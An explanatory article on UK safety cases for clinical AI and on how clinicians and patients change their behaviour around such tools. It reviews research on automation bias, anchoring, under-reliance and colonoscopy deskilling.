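# Monitoring how clinical AI changes clinicians and patients, and whether those changes belong in a safety case

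## What is a safety case for clinical AI, and where do clinicians and patients appear in it?

Clinical AI is software based on machine learning that informs or performs a step in patient care, such as reading a scan, suggesting a diagnosis or drafting a note. After a hospital or GP practice starts using such a tool routinely, clinicians may check its output less carefully than they did in the first month, or get out of practice at working without it. Patients may tell their doctor different things when software is listening. A safety case is the formal argument that a tool is safe enough to use, and it often depends on clinicians and patients behaving in certain ways.

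### Kinds of clinical AI

Image-reading tools mark suspected abnormalities on an X-ray, a CT scan or the live video of a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel). Risk scores use a patient's records to estimate how likely an event is, such as a sudden deterioration, and usually reach the clinician as an alert. Decision support built on language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) answers a clinician's questions or proposes diagnoses and treatments. Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note from the audio. Around 40 per cent of UK GPs reportedly use one (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*).

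These uses carry different risks, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* sorts them by the oversight they need. Summaries of a patient's chart need only ordinary professional review. Diagnostic suggestions, risk alerts and imaging prioritisation need local validation, mandatory human review, audit trails and a way to report errors. The framework advises clinicians to avoid autonomous diagnosis unless formal evidence and governance support it. For all the other uses, the advice assumes that a professional looks at the output before anyone acts on it.

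One example of clinical AI is a tool that reads chest X-rays and marks areas that may show a tumour or a collapsed lung. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting images) accepts or rejects each mark and writes the report. Some hospitals have used similar software only to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, tested this use, and Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reported that it did not significantly reduce the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis.

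### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry and were later adopted by petrochemical plants, the military and the railways in the UK, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. The same study protocol contrasts them with compliance-based approaches, in which a technology counts as safe if its makers have followed specific technical standards. A safety case is usually risk-based, which means its writers have to show that they have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. A risk-based argument can therefore cover any risk that someone identifies, including one that arises in the users, rather than only the risks that a list of standards fixes in advance.

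A safety case supports a top-level claim. For the chest X-ray tool, the claim might be that this version of the software is acceptably safe for marking suspected abnormalities on adult chest X-rays at this hospital, where a radiologist reads every image. Each qualification limits what the hospital has to show. If the hospital wants to use the tool on children, or to let it clear normal images without anyone reading them, it needs a new claim.

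The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together support it. Typically, these are that the team has identified the hazards (the ways the tool could contribute to harm), that each hazard has a safety control (anything relied on to prevent the hazard or limit its harm), and that the remaining risk is tolerable.

Each of the smaller claims then needs evidence, which can come from hazard analyses, design specifications, testing or studies of the tool in use. For the X-ray tool, one piece of evidence would be its miss rate on a set of images with known diagnoses.

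Assumptions are the statements that the argument needs but the evidence does not establish. Examples might be that the hospital's X-ray machines resemble those that produced the test images, or that the radiologist looks at the whole image and not only at the marked areas. Writers easily leave assumptions out because they seem obvious. The Health Foundation, a British charity quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argues that writing a safety case exposes assumptions people had been making silently and lets others question them.

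The argument is based on the hazard log, a running record of what could cause harm. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the log as the document that underpins the whole evaluation. Each entry covers a hazard, its potential clinical impact, the controls, and a final assessment of risk, based on how likely and severe the harm is. The following entries are invented examples for the X-ray tool.

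| Hazard | Possible harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool leaves a lung tumour unmarked | Late diagnosis | Radiologist reads the whole image, marked or not | Low, if radiologists find most of what the tool misses |
| Tool marks a harmless shadow | Unnecessary CT scan | Radiologist compares earlier images and rejects the mark | Low |
| Tool places an urgent image low in the queue | Delayed treatment of a collapsed lung | Time limit for reading every image; referring doctor can phone | Low, if staff keep to the limit |

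Each entry starts from something that could happen to a patient. For example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation as part of the safety assurance of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment.

### DCB0129 and DCB0160

In England, two NHS standards formalise this method. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy and use them. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in risk management. The officer may run hazard workshops, judge the evidence that a risk is under control, and review the hazard log and the safety case report.

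Under the two standards, the manufacturer analyses its product and passes the findings to the hospital, which then makes its own assessment based on how it will configure and use the product. For the X-ray tool, the manufacturer can measure accuracy on an archive of images, but only the hospital knows how many images a radiologist reads in an hour, or whether junior doctors act on the tool's marks at night before any radiologist has seen them.

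Both the manufacturer and the hospital have to maintain the safety case after launch. NHS England expects a safety incident log throughout the product's life and a process for reassessing risks that come to light in use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medical devices, says in *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* that a hospital has to assess the effect of any update the developer makes and should monitor the tool continuously. The agency cites DCB0160 as the legal basis in England and Wales. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing data on a tool and its use after it enters routine care, whoever does it. Post-market surveillance is narrower. It is the manufacturer's legal duty to gather and act on experience with a medical device after sale, and hospitals are expected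 to help.

NHS England's general guidance calls compliance with the standards mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says, more precisely, that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has created stronger powers. An amendment in force since July 2025 changed the duty to "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows that duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England says future revisions of the standards are likely to use these powers.

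NHS England held 11 focus groups on revising the standards in the first half of 2025 and into July. Participants said that the standards did not cover AI governance and that monitoring after implementation was too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The promised response report does not appear to have been published by early December, so the 2018 texts still apply.

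In its questionnaire on the revision, NHS England asks whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI and whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. Software that marks suspected disease on an X-ray is normally a medical device, so excluding devices could take the X-ray tool out of scope. None of the 41 questions is about changes in how clinicians or patients act around a tool, although respondents could raise such changes under several open questions. Separately, in device regulation, the MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, with stronger assurance after sale among its priorities, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes no immediate change in the law.

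### Clinicians as a control, patients as a source

Clinicians appear in the safety case mainly in the "control" column of the hazard log. For example, when the X-ray tool leaves a tumour unmarked, the radiologist's own reading protects the patient.

The clinician's check of an ambient scribe's output also helps determine whether the scribe is legally a medical device. Under MHRA (2026) guidance, a scribe is a medical device if it supports diagnosis, or if it places orders without a clinician's review, but not if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. Clinicians remain responsible for verifying the drafts. If they stopped reading them closely, the product's legal status would stay the same, but their check would provide less protection.

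Researchers often name human oversight as a control without measuring it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that four of 11 studies described ways of reducing risk, including human oversight. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the AI's recommendations.

The methods available for writing safety cases may be part of the reason. A prominent one, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), guides developers through six stages of a model's life cycle and supplies argument patterns for each. NHS England's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts it to health. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, methods of this type help to show that the AI function is safe but do not fully address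 how clinicians and the AI interact. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects on AI and autonomous systems, seven of them in health and social care. Only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, applied a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings into which the technology goes.

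Patients appear less visibly, as a source of information. The radiologist uses a request form to help interpret the X-ray, and much of what is on the form (a cough, weight loss, years of smoking) came from the patient. An AI scribe depends on the patient far more directly, since it can only write down what someone says in the room. A University of Edinburgh study covered by Eastern Eye suggests that patients may hold back sensitive facts because AI is processing the consultation. If they do, the note can accurately record what was said and still mislead the next doctor.

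Several terms describe how the human control can fail. Reliance is what a person does with AI advice, and it is measured by behaviour. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust is a person's attitude to the tool, usually measured by questionnaire, and it can differ from reliance. For example, a radiologist may say in a survey that she distrusts the software and still accept nearly every mark it makes at the end of a long shift.

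Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough independent checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it does not flag. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, uses a narrower definition that covers only accepting the AI's suggestion without sufficient scrutiny. That definition excludes cases where the AI fails to mark a tumour and the clinician misses it too, because there is no suggestion to accept. Deskilling is a decline in a clinician's unaided performance after a period of working with AI. It matters even while the AI is in use, because clinicians need their unaided skill to find what the AI has missed.

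### Drift in the model and drift in its users

Regulators usually use "drift" to refer to the model. The MHRA defines it as a decay in the model's performance and accuracy over time, and describes two main types. In data drift, the inputs start to differ from the training data, for example because the local population has aged. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and what the model predicts changes, as when a new Covid-19 variant brings different symptoms. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists on monitoring imaging AI adds software updates and differences in scanners and protocols as causes of changing performance. The MHRA tells hospitals to monitor for model drift, but its guidance on drift does not mention drift in the people who use the technology.

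Behavioural drift is a sustained change over time in how clinicians or patients act around a tool, whether or not the tool itself has changed. A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let *t* be the share of tumours that the X-ray tool marks, and *c* the share of unmarked tumours that radiologists find for themselves. If radiologists never reject a correct mark, the share of tumours found is

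*t* + (1 − *t*) × *c*

Suppose the tool finds 90 of every 100 tumours and radiologists find 8 of the 10 it misses, for a total of 98. If the tool finds only 85 and radiologists still find four-fifths of those it misses, the total falls to 97. If the tool stays at 90 but radiologists find only 5 of the 10 it misses, the total falls to 95. In this invented example, a hospital that tracked only *t*, the tool's own detection rate, would notice the first loss but not the second, which is larger.

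The two kinds of drift can also cause each other. If GPs order more chest X-rays because they know that software will screen them, the tool processes images from healthier patients than before, which is data drift caused by a change in behaviour.

Such changes do occur in real departments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI tool to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell sharply over the first two years and then levelled off. The study does not settle whether the decline reflects appropriate trust or excessive reliance, and notes that a hospital's incentives to avoid missed diagnoses and liability may also have reduced disagreement.

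The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches or accepts the AI output. A CUSUM chart, which adds up the differences between observed and expected results, can detect a small sustained shift in this rate. To interpret the shift, a hospital also needs a baseline for how clinicians and patients behaved before the tool, or would behave now without it. Even with a baseline, a rising agreement rate cannot show whether radiologists still catch the tool's mistakes. A seeded error test checks this more directly by placing AI outputs known to be wrong among cases under controlled conditions and counting how many the clinicians catch.

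## How can AI advice change a clinician's judgement?

A radiologist who uses an AI tool that marks chest X-rays can go wrong in several ways. She may accept a mistaken mark, or overlook a tumour because the tool did not mark it. If the tool gives a number, such as a probability of cancer, she may move her own estimate towards it. After enough false alarms, she may stop paying attention to the marks. If the tool keeps making the same kind of error, she may not notice, even when her patients' later results reveal it. Researchers have tested most of these effects in short experiments, nearly always outside patient care.

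### Following wrong advice

Following a wrong automated recommendation is called an error of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that demonstrated such errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

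When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3 per cent and very experienced ones 82.3 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 per cent. The three groups performed almost equally when the advice was right, so a hospital that checked accuracy only on those cases would not have learned which radiologists could catch an error. The size of the fall may be different in practice, because the suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases and a department would probably notice a tool that was wrong so often.

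Clinicians also follow wrong output from real systems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted the computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

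A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which might make errors harder to spot. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written case descriptions) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, alongside the usual references. One group could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

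Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9 per cent with unmodified recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. For the physician's top-choice diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that ChatGPT use was optional and that about 70 per cent of participants in each group used it.

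Physicians who received a wrong recommendation lost the help that a right one would have given them, and some were also led away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Because the trial had no group working without AI, we can't tell how much of the 14-point gap came from each. The gap is also an average over all the vignettes, and half of those in the flawed group came with sound advice, so it was presumably wider on the other half.

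### Missing what the tool does not flag

An error of omission occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The usual explanation is that people search less when a machine is searching too. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who studied automation in aviation and argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process fully what they have. A radiologist may assume that an unmarked X-ray shows no problem, or stop searching after checking the one area the tool marked.

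There is less experimental evidence on errors of omission than on errors of commission, partly because of how researchers count errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses the "negative consultation", a measure proposed in a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. It counts cases in which a clinician is right when working alone but changes to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The measure is clean, but it leaves out omissions, as do definitions of automation bias that cover only accepted advice. Dratsch's radiologists and Qazi's physicians also had explicit recommendations to accept or reject. For an X-ray tool, there is therefore least evidence on the error that may matter most, in which the tool fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it.

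### Anchoring on a first suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A clinician anchored by an AI's answer may settle somewhere between that answer and her own, rather than accept it outright.

Rosbach and colleagues measured this in pathology, where specialists estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing, for instance, requires about 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage and sends a sample below the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

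The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, first judged 20 tissue images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

AI advice reduced participants' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of their final answers, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, a pathologist who estimated 20 per cent alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40 per cent would settle on about 29 per cent, moving the sample above the 25 per cent threshold. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time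 pressure.

Moving towards advice can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that a person who receives independent, well-meant advice should move about halfway towards it, although people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way. The problem was that participants also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though by less than towards its better ones.

Participants switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent threshold, where treatment could change, 67 times in 560 assessments. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, even though the AI reduced the average error. There were 19 harmful switches with a countdown and 19 without, but the resulting answers were further from the truth with a countdown (27.8 points on average) than without one (19.4).

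The study counted 38 harmful switches in 560 assessments and reports this as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent in earlier medical studies. The chance of giving up a right answer when the AI is wrong must be higher than 7 per cent, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the participant's first answer was wrong. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates vary a good deal on this task, and no group repeated it without AI to show how often a second estimate crosses the threshold anyway.

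### Ignoring the tool

Under-reliance is also called disuse, a term that *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) takes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. People may disuse a system because they overrate their own ability, cannot interpret the system, or have seen it make mistakes.

False alarms expose clinicians to many of a tool's mistakes. If 1 in 100 chest X-rays shows a collapsed lung, and a tool marks 90 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the rest, it will produce 90 correct marks and 495 false ones in 10,000 X-rays. A radiologist who dismissed every mark without looking would be right about 85 per cent of the time, so her experience with the tool would give her little reason to stop, even though she would be dismissing all 90 correct marks.

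In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found what looks like disuse. They randomised 50 physicians to diagnose vignettes with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to better answers failed to use them, perhaps because they did not know how to prompt the model rather than because they rejected what it told them.

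Disuse may even be the more common failure in some settings. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, cite controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which clinicians rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians who had tried a decision support system often said they went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the reason for a recommendation. Doing so protects patients from wrong recommendations but also deprives them of correct ones that are hard to explain.

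### Failing to learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians find out from their patients' outcomes that a tool is wrong. They ran two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were working doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

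The labels did not affect recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' rating | Right answer |
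|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors withheld an effective drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked.

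This happened partly because the label influenced which evidence the doctors collected. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated. With so few untreated patients, it is hard to tell whether the drug caused a recovery or the patient would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues describe this as a possible form of confirmation bias, in which people use a treatment mainly where they expect it to succeed.

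Vinas and colleagues also consider whether it was reasonable for the doctors to defer to the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. They reply that this might excuse the decisions to treat but hardly excuses the final ratings, since the doctors had the recovery data in front of them. The experiments show the influence of a wrong label more clearly than any special influence of AI, because no group of doctors received the labels from a human source, and the same team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public with labels that were not attributed to AI.

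Even so, the conditions for learning were far better than in most hospitals, because each outcome appeared immediately and the error was the same throughout. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the tool also missed may not find out until a year later, or may never find out.

### Who is most affected?

Inexperienced clinicians are usually more likely to follow wrong advice. Dratsch's results suggest this, and in the pathology study reliance on the AI fell with each step up in years of experience. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. But even Dratsch's most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Bjelogrlic and colleagues add that experts may be more prone to disuse.

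Confidence is a less dependable guide to how much clinicians rely on AI. Pathologists who had felt sure of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt sure while using it relied on it more. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither doctors' general views of AI nor their views of this particular AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. A staff survey about trust could therefore miss the people most likely to follow a wrong label.

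### What do training, explanations and deciding first achieve?

Training did not fully protect physicians from being misled by AI advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done considerably worse.

Explanations are often proposed as a safeguard, on the theory that a clinician who sees the AI's reasons can judge them. In a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite, systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy, and standard explanations did not prevent this. Explanations seem to help when they make checking the answer easier than accepting it blindly. An outline around a suspected tumour might do this, since the radiologist can look directly at the spot. A paragraph of plausible reasoning may have the opposite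 effect, and a researcher in the Columbia article suggests that a less experienced user can treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its accuracy. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

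The true benefit could be small, and the design cannot show which cue produced it. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. It came from the average rating of three other language models, which were checking errors the researchers had planted. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others with similar training may make the same one, and the light would then be green.

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer should prevent anchoring. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared 70 US physicians who saw analysis from a specially instructed version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the analysis. The 3-point difference was not statistically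 significant, although physicians who saw the AI first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, the score for these decisions rose after the AI's input in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Deciding first may still help physicians when the AI is wrong. The researchers planted no errors and the AI performed well alone, so physicians who relied on it early were mostly relying on good advice. To test whether deciding first protects against wrong advice, a study would need to vary both when physicians see the advice and whether it is correct.

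The trial also revealed a problem with having physicians decide first. They pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The AI's answer is less useful as a second opinion if the physician's answer has influenced it. An X-ray tool that processes only the image avoids this problem, provided that the radiologist records her reading before the marks appear. Deciding first takes more time and is less convenient, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues note that designs which force people to think first tend to be less usable.

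*Do as AI say*, an experiment on how physicians respond to advice about chest X-rays, proposes letting new users practise on a library of cases selected to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. This would give clinicians some of the feedback they rarely get in routine work, but the article presents the proposal as an open research question.

### What can a short experiment not show?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases. Clinicians in these studies do not have to examine anyone, choose what to ask, or deal with the consequences of their decisions. The AI's advice is also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a tool in service. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because frequent errors give participants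 more chances to become suspicious, while a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases may make them less vigilant.

One trial in real care found no sign of the laboratory effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment from the chatbot, because the notes would also look alike if it mostly suggested what they were going to write anyway.

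An experiment that lasts an hour also can't show what happens over months. The effect of AI advice could grow, because checking a tool that is nearly always right feels like wasted effort, and because deskilling may make its errors harder to catch. It could fade as clinicians learn which kinds of image the tool gets wrong. It could also reverse if a run of false alarms or one serious miss leads a department to ignore the tool. The radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study took about two years to settle into a stable pattern. The pathologists who gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 had used it for 20 images, so that weight might change with longer use.

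## Do clinicians lose unaided skill after routine use of AI?

Clinicians may lose unaided skill after routine use of AI, but nearly all the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and the studies disagree. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in fewer patients after the centres introduced AI than before. A Norwegian trial and a Japanese study found no such fall. Deskilling is easier to study in colonoscopy than in chest X-ray reading because colonoscopy already has a standard measure of how often doctors find these growths.

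### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back. She is looking for polyps (growths on the lining), especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An adenoma usually takes 5 to 10 years to become cancerous, so removing it in time prevents the disease. Endoscopists miss 10 to 20 per cent of adenomas, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*.

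Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether to look more closely and whether to remove it. The software does roughly what the chest X-ray tool does, but on a moving image.

The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Zhang and colleagues report that each one-percentage-point rise in the rate is associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, and that about 1 patient in 1,000 develops such a cancer each year. If the association held exactly, a six-point fall in the rate would raise the risk by about a fifth, or two extra cancers a year among 10,000 patients. The effect could be smaller if the missed adenomas were mostly tiny.

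AI usually raises the adenoma detection rate while it is switched on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. But many of the extra adenomas are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

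### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares adenoma detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres installed an Olympus polyp detector in late 2021. It covers roughly three months on each side, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when staff were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

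Before the AI was introduced, the clinicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (patients with one found divided by patients with none found) were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

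The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, and their equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. Patients who came for a diagnostic colonoscopy, the group that Budzyń and colleagues analysed, had whichever setting applied that day, so endoscopists could not choose when to use the AI. If they had chosen, for instance by saving it for patients they expected to have polyps, we could learn little from the comparison. Zhou still considers the account of patient selection incomplete, and says it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomised.

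Even perfect randomisation by date would make the later patients with and without AI comparable only to each other, not to the earlier patients, and there is good reason to think the earlier and later patients differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The later patients without AI were slightly younger and more often male, which the analysis took into account. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. If people from the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

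In the later colonoscopies with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier trial of the same device had raised detection by a relative 20 per cent or so. If the later patients had been similar and the AI had helped as much as in the trial, the rate would have been about 34 per cent. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would weaken the case for deskilling. The AI may also have helped less in routine use than in the trial. Or the endoscopists may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, which would be worse for patients than a loss of skill that appears only when the AI is off.

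In the second period, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but both rates were below the original 28.4. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials would have exaggerated AI's benefit if the endoscopists in their control groups had also become worse without it. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the control-group endoscopists in each trial had used AI.

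Some other results are less worrying. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, the kind most likely to become cancer, was about 0.06 in both periods. Endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. The fall in the adenoma detection rate also varied a lot between centres. It was largest, at 12.1 percentage points, in the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

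### Lost skill or less effort?

Three months of exposure to AI is short for a true loss of skill. The study included 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist. The endoscopists would have done some more in screening and among the excluded procedures, but it still seems unlikely that doctors with decades of experience lost their ability to recognize adenomas that quickly.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps might keep doing so when working without it. This would count as deskilling as the term is used here, since unaided performance would be worse, but it might be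 quicker to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title. They argue that once a tool does a task reliably, clinicians may practise it less and give more attention to other tasks. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing the whole lining, including its blind spots. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. We can't test this idea with the Polish data. The data don't include withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, so we don't even know whether the endoscopists had started to hurry.

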